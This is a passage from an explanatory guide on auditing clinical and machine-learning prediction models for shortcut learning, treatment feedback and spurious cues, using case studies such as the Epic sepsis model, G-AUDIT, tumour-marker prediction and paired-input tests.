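Clinicians' decisions can also enter a model's inputs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the Epic sepsis model, a widely used commercial system that scores hospital patients every 20 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested it on records of 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical center between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis.

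Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The researchers therefore scored the model on predictions made before each of three successively earlier cut-offs.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
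|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. A doctor's order would work like the spurious cue S, because it accompanies sepsis only when a doctor already suspects sepsis. It is absent for the patients whom doctors have overlooked, who are the ones an alert could help most. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, said in remarks published by Becker's Hospital Review that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

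The figures don't prove that the model relies on the orders, since Kamran and colleagues did not change the orders and rerun it. Early predictions also use less data, so the researchers also compared stays with similar numbers of orders. Their scoring rule may have lowered the early results too, because it used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and patients without sepsis usually had more chances to get a high one. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria after 5 hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours.

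A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the model in other clinical workflows and reported better patient outcomes. This is compatible with the low AUROC, because an alert might prompt a doctor to act sooner on an existing suspicion. Even so, a checker should record the time of each prediction and clinical action, and score the predictions that came early enough to be useful.

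### Why untreated patients can mislead

Judging the model only on untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment can't have changed, can mislead because clinicians usually treat the sickest patients first. It would work in the infection example, where clinicians ignored severity. Suppose instead that half of the flagged patients are severe cases with a 60% risk if untreated and the other half are mild cases with a 20% risk, so the average is still 40%.

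| Flagged patients | Number | Treated | Untreated | Infections among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 475 | 25 | 15 |
| Mild | 500 | 325 | 175 | 35 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 50 |

Only 25% of the untreated patients get an infection, so the correct estimate of 40% still looks too high. Across all flagged patients, treated and untreated, the rate is 22.5%. If a developer refitted the model to that figure, the 25% rate among untreated patients would seem to confirm it.

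If the hospital records severity, it can correct the error by weighting untreated patients to represent all patients of the same severity. Each weight is one divided by the probability of going untreated, which gives 1/0.05 = 20 for a severe case and 1/0.35, or about 2.9, for a mild one. The 15 severe infections then count as 300 and the 35 mild ones as 100, which gives the correct rate of 400 per 1,000.

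Weighting works only if every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated, a condition called positivity. If clinicians treated 99% of severe cases, five untreated patients would have to represent 500, and one more infection among them would raise the estimate by 10 points. Feng and colleagues note that a more accurate model makes this problem more likely.

Weighting also requires conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients who look alike in the records, the treated and the untreated would have had the same risk without treatment. If clinicians see severity but don't record it, every untreated patient gets a weight of 5 and the estimate stays at 25%.

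### Monitoring conditional performance

The probability of treatment can change as clinicians gain or lose trust in a model. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that doesn't require estimating this probability. The method monitors conditional performance, meaning the event rate among untreated patients who share a predicted risk and, if necessary, other characteristics. Marginal measures, such as overall accuracy or AUROC, depend on which mix of patients goes untreated. For example, if the event rate without treatment is 60% in severe cases and 20% in mild ones, treating more of the mild cases would raise the overall rate among the untreated but leave the rate within each group unchanged.

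The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep only the untreated patients, and choose the variables that influence treatment, starting with the model's prediction.
2. Use an initial group of these patients, from a stable period, to estimate how the outcome depends on those variables.
3. For each new untreated patient, compare the outcome with the risk expected from earlier patients.
4. Add up the differences from every possible starting date to the present, weighting them by the chosen variables, and take the largest total. This is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.
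5. Raise an alarm if the total is larger than chance would normally produce if nothing had changed.

If developers keep retraining the model, they need to use separate patients for retraining and for monitoring.

The method works if either conditional exchangeability holds or the bias from clinicians' use of unrecorded information stays constant. In the severity example, the untreated patients have a 25% infection rate when the true untreated risk is 40%. If that 15-point bias stayed constant, a rise to 35% among the untreated would mean that the true risk had risen to 50%. But if clinicians get better at recognising severe cases and treat 99% of them, while still treating 800 patients overall, the rate among the untreated falls to 21% even though nobody's underlying risk has changed.

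Feng and colleagues simulated a similar failure. When treatment decisions changed at the same moment as the model's performance, the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%. Heavy trust in the model also delayed detection when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of those patients went untreated.

They then applied the method to past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm in late 2020 and placed the start of the change in May, during the pandemic, when the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and was operating on different kinds of patients. The model had not guided anyone's care, so this test shows that the method can detect drift but not that it can handle feedback.

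The procedure has a more basic limitation as a way to find a wrong internal model, because it detects only change. An error that was there from the start becomes part of the baseline, so a model that relies on a shortcut will not set off the alarm until the shortcut's link to the outcome weakens.

Feng and colleagues (2023) compare six options for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can choose whether to schedule a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. Each option combines one of three criteria with either ordinary records or randomised treatment.

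| What the monitor checks | Needs with ordinary records | Needs with randomised treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The average shares of "yes" and "no" predictions that prove right stay above set limits | Positivity, exchangeability and a preliminary study of treatment decisions | Positivity, which the hospital can guarantee |
| The same shares stay above set limits in each chosen subgroup | The same, plus limits for each subgroup | Positivity, plus limits for each subgroup |
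| Predicted risks are not more extreme than true risks in any subgroup | Exchangeability | No further assumption about treatment |

In simulations, a method that ignored the effects of treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a problem and sometimes among the slowest. Among methods that accounted for those effects, the ones using the third criterion detected problems most reliably, and they did about as well with ordinary records as with randomised treatment. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients who had the follow-up appointment, the less common choice, but slowed it when the change affected patients who did not have one.

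Feng and colleagues conclude that ordinary records with the third criterion would be reasonable for this model. But their simulated clinicians had no unrecorded information about the patients, so the comparison leaves out the main reason to randomise. The third criterion also requires the model to have been well calibrated for every subgroup at the start, because an existing error in even a small subgroup can set off an alarm.

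### Feedback that confirms a wrong belief

If clinicians treat every flagged patient, the records contain no evidence about untreated risk. Suppose a hospital believes these patients have a 40% risk and that treatment halves it. It treats them all, observes a rate of 20% and takes this as confirmation. It would observe the same rate if the treatment did nothing and the risk had always been 20%.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses the term "steady state" for a situation in which an agent takes the action that seems best given its causal beliefs, sees a result that gives it no reason to change them, and so repeats the action. In the paper's example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning before dawn because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. Skipping the ritual once would disprove the belief, but nobody who holds it would take the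 risk.

Acting on a wrong belief can also expose it. In another of their examples, a colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the number of snakes to fall. People breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the number rises. The governor discovers his mistake because the bounty has a result that his causal model did not predict, whereas the tribe's chosen action always has the result it expects.

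An error can therefore persist without the entrenchment that Chang describes, simply because the agent never does anything that would contradict it.

Halpern and colleagues prove that if the environment involves no chance, an agent that keeps updating its beliefs eventually reaches a steady state, which may still include wrong beliefs. If the environment does involve chance, the agent may never reach one. In their example, an agent believes that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually succeed 50% of the time. Whichever action the agent uses starts to look like the worse one, so the agent switches between them forever.

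An AI system that learned by imitating people can also be wrong about the results of its own actions. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe an expert who uses private information to buy stocks that are about to rise and sell stocks that are about to fall. A model trained on the expert's trades, without the private information, learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. When it trades on its own, it chooses at random and predicts a profit every time, but it loses half the time.

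Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and their results removes this error. This feedback helps because the model's choices don't depend on the private information, so its trades amount to a randomised experiment. More feedback would help the tribe only if it sometimes skipped the ritual.

### Randomising some decisions

A hospital can obtain the missing evidence by choosing at random some flagged patients who will not be treated. Random selection makes them similar on average to the other flagged patients, even in ways that nobody recorded. To distinguish a true untreated risk of 40% from the refitted model's 24%, the number of untreated patients needed is

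n = (1.96 √(0.24 × 0.76) + 0.84 √(0.40 × 0.60))² / (0.40 − 0.24)² ≈ 61.

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Leaving 61 patients untreated would cause about 12 extra infections, because each patient's risk is 20 percentage points higher without treatment. If the treatment is known to prevent death or serious injury, withholding it to check a model is unethical. Randomising treatment is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, when the outcome is mild and patients consent, or when there isn't enough treatment for everyone and a lottery would be a fair way to allocate it.

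Hospitals can also randomise who sees the prediction and leave treatment to the clinicians. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performativity, describes hold-out sets, which are groups of people whose care the model is not allowed to influence. It notes that these sets are hard to set up for some models, including those that predict readmission or death.

Randomising the display requires more patients. Suppose clinicians who don't see the flag would still treat 30% of the patients in the infection example. The infection rate would be 34% without the flag and 24% with it, and reliably detecting the difference would take about 320 patients in each group. The difference measures the effect of showing the flag, so a checker has to extrapolate to estimate the untreated risk. Reducing treatment from 80% to 30% of patients raises the rate by 10 points, so reducing it to zero should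 add another 6 points, giving an untreated risk of 40%. This calculation assumes that the flag affects patients only through treatment, and that treatment works as well for patients whose care the flag changed as for everyone else.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising which caregivers get the model, much as Cooper and colleagues proposed for pneumonia. Randomising this way is the most direct way to find out whether using the model helps patients, but it doesn't by itself show that the model's predictions are right.

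Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test for use before a model is trained or released. They assign "yes" and "no" predictions at random, let people act on them, and use a standard significance test to compare the outcomes. If the outcome rates in the two groups are a and b, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group at the 5% level is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

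With rates of 40% and 20%, N is about 40. But the formula sets the expected test result at the threshold for significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 82 cases in each group. Acting on random predictions can also be as harmful as randomly withholding treatment.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from a fashion website that had placed recommended items in random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test found an effect in the men's section but not in the women's. The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. The lack of a detected effect in the women's section is weak evidence that position didn't matter there. They acknowledge that their test can show that predictions change outcomes but can't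 rule it out, because opposite effects in different groups can cancel out.

A hospital that can't randomise anything may be able to compare patients just above its treatment threshold with those just below it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a design of this kind, called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 30%, patients with predicted risks of 29% and 31% should be very similar except in the treatment they are assigned. The comparison requires that clinicians can't alter the inputs to move a patient across the threshold, and it becomes harder to interpret if the hospital updates the model or the threshold in response to earlier patients' outcomes. It also gives no direct evidence about patients far above the threshold.

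## Listing the shortcuts the model could be using

Once a checker knows how the outcome record came about, the next step is to list the features that could serve as shortcuts. The checker can do most of this with only the logs and help from people who know how the hospital collected its data.

### Drawing a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. A checker should draw it with the clinicians, technicians and clerks who produced the data, because many shortcuts come from routines that developers never see.

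1. Write down the outcome as the records define it, the inputs the model receives, and anything that affects either.
2. Draw an arrow wherever changing one variable would change another. Use a double-headed arrow if two variables share a cause that nobody recorded.
3. Add a point for inclusion in the dataset, with arrows from whatever affects it, such as who had a biopsy.
4. Trace each route between an input and the outcome, and mark those that depend on a local practice.

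A model that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs might use the clinic as a shortcut. Specialist clinics see more cancer, and each clinic has its own camera, so traces of the camera in the image could predict the diagnosis.

The checker should also record each case's site, device, date and file format, who assigned the label, and which values are missing. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* suggests comparing how these attributes are distributed. Diagnoses may reasonably vary with a patient's age, but a link between age and the type of slide scanner would suggest a problem in how people assembled the set of slides.

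Data can rule out some diagrams but rarely leave only one, because completely different causal models can produce indistinguishable data, as *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) notes. The 200 cases in the two-cue example fit all three causal structures compared earlier. But they count against adding an arrow from C to S, because the cues are independent among patients with the same outcome.

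### Scoring the recorded attributes

A hospital may record dozens of attributes, so a checker needs some way to rank them. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present an audit called G-AUDIT that gives each attribute two scores:

- Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about label Y and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing attribute A. The audit scales it so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1.
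- Detectability measures how easily a model could read the attribute from the input. The auditor trains a separate model to predict the attribute, then computes the mutual information between its predictions and the true values, using only cases that it did not train on.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. For example, even if a hospital code predicts illness, the model can't use it as a shortcut when nothing in the input reveals the hospital.

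In the two-cue example, the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. Seeing S reduces it to 0.47 bits, so S has a utility of 0.53. C has the same utility, and the model receives both cues directly, so the audit ranks them equally. Drenkow and colleagues leave domain experts to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a legitimate feature or a flaw in the dataset.

They applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with labels reduced to benign or malignant.

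| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a network could still infer the original height and width. These are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Audits limited to patient attributes such as age and sex would have missed the original image dimensions.

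In an audit of stigmatising language in medical notes, the clinical specialty was more useful for predicting the label than the patient's race or sex in two of the three tasks. In the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most easily detected attributes were missing values, such as the lack of a temperature reading.

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, but a yes/no attribute that agreed with a balanced outcome in 63% of cases would score about the same. To estimate how much a shortcut could hurt performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with a chosen utility to the images and trained a model on them. They then tested the model on images where the mark always indicated the wrong answer. At the utilities they had found for year, height and width, AUROC fell by about 0.2.

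This is a severe test. The S model in the two-cue example would fall from 0.90 to zero if S always pointed the wrong way, but only to 0.50 if S became random. The estimate is therefore more useful for ranking suspected shortcuts than for predicting how a model will perform at another hospital.

The auditor also needs to know the direction of causation between input and outcome. If a disease shapes the image, the model that predicts the attribute might rely on recognising the disease. Drenkow and colleagues avoid this by training that model separately for each label. If the input describes causes of the outcome, however, separating the cases by label can create a false link. In their example, trauma and disease both cause deaths. Among patients who died, those without trauma wounds are more likely to have had the disease, even if the two are unrelated in the population.

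*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, provides evidence that the ranking works. The researchers inserted artefacts into medical images and trained hundreds of models, and the screening reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts.

But the audit can score only recorded attributes, and it scores them one at a time. Suppose one hospital uses its new scanner for the sickest patients and another uses the same type for the healthiest. Knowing the scanner type alone might then not help predict illness at all, although knowing both the scanner type and the hospital would help a lot.

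A high score also doesn't show that any particular model uses the attribute. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* treats suspected biases as hypotheses and tests each one by altering the data or the model and checking whether performance changes.

### Fitting a baseline on the suspects alone

A checker can fit a simple model to the suspected shortcuts alone to estimate how much of a system's score they could explain. If this baseline does as well as the full system, the system may have learned nothing beyond the shortcuts, and its users could rely on the simpler model instead.

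In the two-cue example, a baseline that uses only S has an AUROC of 0.90. The S model has the same AUROC, but so does the C model, which doesn't use S at all, so matching the baseline doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. A model can also beat the baseline and still rely on S. The model that uses both cues has an AUROC of 0.97 but would still fail in many cases if S changed.

### Evaluating within strata

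Stratified evaluation means splitting the cases by the value of a suspected shortcut and scoring the model separately on each group. Cases in a group share that value, so the model can't use the shortcut to rank them.

Of the 200 cases in the two-cue example, 100 have "yes" for S, and 90 of these have the outcome. The S model gives all 100 the same probability, so every comparison among them between a case with the outcome and a case without it is a tie. The C model still ranks these 100 cases as well as before.

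| Model reads | AUROC, all cases | AUROC, S = "yes" | Accuracy, S = "yes" | Calibration, S = "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | Outputs 0.9 where 98.8% have the outcome, and 0.1 where 50% do |
| S only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 90% | Perfect |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.90 | 90% | Perfect |

Accuracy within the stratum doesn't distinguish the models, and calibration makes the C model look like the faulty one. A hospital that required good calibration at each value of S would select models that use S. AUROC identifies the S model, but the model that uses both cues still scores 0.90 in the stratum, and the only sign of its reliance on S is the drop from 0.97.

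To check whether a drop could be due to chance, a checker can shuffle the values of S among patients with the same outcome, recompute the AUROC within the new strata, and repeat this many times. If few shuffles produce a drop as large as the real one, the model's outputs are probably related to S in a way that the outcome doesn't explain.

The method fails if the necessary strata are empty. In the wristband example, S always agrees with C, so no patient has "yes" for one cue and "no" for the other. Within the stratum where S is "yes", the C model and the S model both give every patient 0.9, so both have an AUROC of 0.50 and the test would wrongly implicate the C model. If S always agreed with the outcome instead, every outcome in that stratum would be "yes", and its AUROC would be undefined.

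Small strata cause similar problems. Only 10 of the 100 cases with "yes" for S lack the outcome, so if the C model misclassified one more of them, its AUROC would fall from 0.90 to 0.85.

If the hospital never recorded S, the checker can't split the cases by it, and splitting them by a substitute may not help much. Suppose the records contain an attribute that matches S in 80% of cases and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Among patients with "yes" for this attribute, the S model's AUROC is 0.83, so a model that relies entirely on the shortcut would seem to depend on it only slightly.

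### Predicting tumour markers from tissue slides

Researchers have trained many networks to predict a tumour's mutations and other molecular markers from images of stained tissue, and some score well overall. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* reports an AUROC of 0.94 for microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, and 0.82 for mutations in the cancer gene BRAF. In colorectal cancer these two markers often occur together, so a network could predict one by recognising the other.

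Dawood and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, looked for this problem in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They identified markers that occurred together, or excluded each other, more often than chance would explain. They then measured AUROC within groups of patients who shared another marker, had a similar number of mutations or had the same tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks).

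According to the published peer-review file, AUROC for MSI dropped substantially among patients with the same BRAF status, and AUROC for BRAF dropped among patients with the same MSI status. Confusing MSI with a BRAF mutation could lead to the wrong treatment, because MSI predicts a response to certain immunotherapy drugs, while doctors treat the most common BRAF mutation with drugs that block particular growth signals.

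The file gives more detail for TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours. The team trained models on endometrial cancer patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and also tested them on patients from another collection, CPTAC.

| Patients | Model predicts | AUROC, all grades | AUROC, high-grade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | TP53 alone | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| TCGA | Many markers together | 0.86 | 0.77 |
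| CPTAC | TP53 alone | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CPTAC | Many markers together | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours from TCGA and 0.36 on those from CPTAC. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the link between TP53 mutations and grade, since the mutations were more common in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less common in them in CPTAC. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that relied only on grade would score about 0.50 among tumours of the same grade. Another cue, visible differences within the high-grade group, or chance probably also contributed to the 0.36 score.

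The team also fitted a baseline on grade alone. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives "accuracy scores" of just over 80% for the networks on certain tasks and about 75% for grade. These are probably AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.75, not percentages of patients classified correctly, because the team told reviewers that it reports AUROC. The gap is small, so the networks added little to what pathologists already record, but this doesn't show that the networks used grade.

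One reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the networks the team had chosen, since other researchers had reported good results from models that predict many markers. The team added models built on TITAN, a network pretrained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports, and found similar drops. One of the added models predicts many markers together.

Another reviewer suggested that differences between patient populations might explain the results, so Dawood and colleagues repeated the analysis on 717 White patients with breast cancer. AUROC for the oestrogen receptor, a marker that guides hormone treatment, still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 for the lowest-grade tumours. This makes race an unlikely explanation, but differences between hospitals or scanners could still explain the results.

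Breast cancer models trained on a single grade had an AUROC of about 0.73 for TP53, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on all grades. However, each was trained on fewer patients, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

A reviewer also asked why doctors would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when they can order the standard laboratory test. The team agreed that the models should not replace laboratory tests and suggested using the models for screening, with a laboratory test to confirm the result. Only the most favourable of the three reviewers assessed the revised paper, so it is unclear whether the other two found the replies convincing.

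A mutation might itself make a tumour more abnormal, in which case grade would be a sign of the mutation. Comparing only tumours of the same grade would then remove some of the real signal, so even a model with the right structure would score lower. The different link between grade and TP53 in CPTAC is therefore better evidence that grade is an unreliable cue than the drop in score among tumours of the same grade.

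### When subgroup results mislead

Checkers often compare a model's performance across groups such as hospitals, age bands or ethnic groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently in different groups. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones in every group. Its accuracy in a group then depends only on how common the disease is there, and is 75% if half the patients are sick and 87% if a tenth are.

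Pfohl and colleagues adjust for this by weighting the whole population to match a group on a chosen characteristic, then subtracting the weighted score from the group's actual score. In this example, if the checker matches the share of sick patients, the weighted score for the healthier group is 87% and the difference disappears.

The causal diagram determines what to match. Matching the outcome works if the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and matching the inputs works if they differ only in their inputs. Either adjustment can fail if the model also receives group membership as an input. A badly fitted model can also pass when the inputs are matched, if it performs equally badly on similar patients in every group.

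Selection bias, in which the dataset leaves out some kinds of people more than others, is harder to correct. Suppose two groups each contain 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, and the C model has an AUROC of 0.90 in both. In one group, everyone has a biopsy and enters the dataset. In the other, doctors biopsy everyone with "yes" for C but only a tenth of those with "no".

| Second group | Sick, C = "yes" | Sick, C = "no" | Healthy, C = "yes" | Healthy, C = "no" |
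|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Patients in the dataset | 90 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The model's AUROC in the second group is now 0.73, although the model works equally well for both groups. It is still perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the recorded patients with "yes" for C are sick, as are 10% of those with "no". This fits a result from Pfohl and colleagues that a model making the best possible use of its inputs and group membership stays calibrated if selection depends only on those inputs or only on the group.

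Calibration can mislead when a patient's outcome affects whether they are in the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes everyone from one group but only the sick and half of the healthy from another. A predicted risk of 50% could match the records of both groups, but the true risk in the second group would be 33%, because there would be 200 healthy people for every 100 sick ones. The records don't show this error, so the checker has to find out how patients entered the dataset.

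### Searching for shortcuts nobody has listed

All of these methods need someone to name a possible shortcut first. Other methods search the data for groups of inputs on which a model performs unusually badly, and a person then has to work out what those inputs have in common.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for regions where a model's probabilities are too high or too low. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an ordinary calibration curve. The method starts with each case's residual r, which is the result (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. A small network then places the cases in a space, and the method estimates the error at a point x by averaging the residuals of nearby cases:

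δ(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ).

The weight K shrinks as the distance between x and case xᵢ grows. The network learns to arrange the cases so that these averages are as far from zero as possible. A penalty keeps it from isolating individual cases, whose residuals are mostly chance.

On artificial data with three clusters, one with no error and two with opposite errors, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 language models on four datasets, using the models' activations as inputs to the small network. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test cases on average.

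In the two-cue example, the method should flag the C model in the 36 cases where the cues disagree. When C is "yes" and S is "no", the model outputs 0.9 but only half the patients have the outcome. The method should find nothing wrong with the model that uses both cues, which is perfectly calibrated at the original hospital. The method finds information that a model isn't using, but a good model may correctly leave that information out.

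Other methods look for clusters of wrong answers. One of them, Domino, groups errors using a representation shared by images and text, which also lets it describe each group in words. In the two-cue example, the S and C models each make 20 errors, and for each model the cues disagree in 18 of them. A person who noticed this might identify the shortcut, but would still need to check which cue each model had followed.

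A shortcut that works perfectly in the available data causes no errors, so clustering the model's errors won't reveal it. A checker can search the correct answers as well by computing a map of which parts of each input influenced the output, then clustering the maps. If the model's answers for one group of X-rays depend mainly on a corner of the image, there may be a hospital label there. For text, a method called UNMASK finds cues automatically.

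Clustering maps can miss a shortcut that affects every image equally, because no group stands out. It can also miss one with no particular location, such as brightness. The maps may also be wrong, so researchers test explanation methods on planted shortcuts.

Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms but can miss weak shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares 12 methods for finding shortcuts in the representations that networks compute from images. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the methods reported one. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but only five methods reported a shortcut when the data contained a weak one, so this rule would have missed it.

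## Testing reliance by changing the inputs

A checker who can run the model can test each suspected shortcut by changing that cue in the input and seeing whether the output changes. This shows whether the model relies on the cue, but not whether the cue is spurious.

### Why setting a cue removes confounding

The C model never reads S, but the two cues usually agree, so in the log of the two-cue example its average output is 0.76 for patients with "yes" for S and 0.24 for those with "no". A checker with only the log could mistake this gap for reliance on S.

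The checker can avoid this problem by setting S. The checker runs the model on a patient's record with S as "yes", then again with S as "no" and everything else unchanged. The patient's illness, age and value of C are the same in both runs, so they can't explain a difference in the output. Doctors can't do this with a treatment, but a model can process the same record any number of times.

The average change over n cases measures reliance on S:

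R = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ, S = yes) − f(xᵢ, S = no)].

Here f is the model's predicted probability and xᵢ is the rest of the record for case i.

| Model reads | Gap in average output between S = "yes" and S = "no" in the log | Average change when the checker sets S | Yes/no answers that change when S flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.51 | 0 | None |
| S only | 0.80 | 0.80 | All |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.49 | Half, if it guesses when the cues disagree |

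The log can't separate the last two models, but the test can.

If a cue raises the output for some patients and lowers it for others, the changes can cancel out in the average and hide the model's reliance on the cue. A checker should therefore also report the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, and the results for important subgroups.

Counting changed answers is less sensitive than comparing probabilities. In the earlier example, the model trained on two hospitals outputs 0.95 when both cues are "yes" and 0.79 when only C is. Flipping S changes its output by 0.16 but never moves it across 0.5, so a checker who counted only changed answers would conclude that the model ignores S.

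### Running a paired-input test

1. Choose a cue from the list of suspects. Before running anything, decide which output to compare and how large a change would matter.
2. Draw cases at random from those the system handles in use, and make a second version of each with the cue changed.
3. Check that the edit changed the cue and left the causal content intact. Someone who hasn't seen the model's answers should judge whether the right answer is still the same.
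4. Make a neutral edit to the same cases, about as large as the first, to something that shouldn't affect the answer.
5. Run every version in the same setup that users have, several times if the outputs vary between runs.
6. Report the change under the cue edit, the change under the neutral edit and the difference between them, with an interval.

The neutral edit is needed because some models change their answers after almost any edit. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models respond to the content of a question or only to its wording. Changing the content always changes the wording too, so they made two versions of questions such as "What is 50 times 20?" One hid a number, which made the question unanswerable, and the other hid a nearby word that didn't matter. They subtracted the share of answers that changed in the second version from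 the share that changed in the first. Most models they tested responded more to the change in content.

The same subtraction works for a shortcut. Suppose a checker edits 300 cases, and the cue edit changes 24 answers while the neutral edit changes 15. The two edits change the same 4 cases, so 20 cases change only under the cue edit and 11 only under the neutral one. The difference is 9 in 300, or 3 percentage points, and its approximate 95% interval is

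(20 − 11)/300 ± 1.96 × √(20 + 11 − 9²/300)/300,

which runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. Without the neutral edit, the checker would have reported that the cue changes 8% of answers. With it, the test hasn't established that the cue matters at all.

If no answer changes, the result still needs an upper bound on the change rate. A model that changed its answer in a share p of cases would pass 300 independent flips without a change with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of flips, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 flips. Ten edited versions of each of 30 records don't count as 300 independent flips, because a model that ignores the cue in one version of a record will probably ignore it in the others.

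### Finding and testing cues in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate most of this procedure for text classifiers.

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, such as whether a sentence contains "never".
2. A second language model checks the programs, and the system repairs faulty ones and merges duplicates.
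3. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and do so again in another part.
4. A screen looks at cases where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often there than in cases without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the next step.
5. A language model removes the pattern from real examples with as small an edit as it can. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model judges whether the meaning is intact. Failed edits go back with comments for another try.
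6. The system measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. It counts the pattern as used if the average fall is statistically significant and exceeds a set minimum.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, after training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the filter, including heavy word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six, with the same result for three random seeds. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was one of the patterns most strongly tied to a label in the data. Someone who checked only the data would have wrongly concluded that both models relied on it.

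In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. If the other 6% changed the right answer, and a sound classifier responded by lowering its probability from 0.9 to 0.1, these faulty edits alone would produce an average fall of 4.8 percentage points, which is above the system's minimum of 3. Faulty edits probably had a smaller effect than this, since three of the patterns that BERT used had almost no effect on RoBERTa, but an effect just above the minimum would still be weak evidence.

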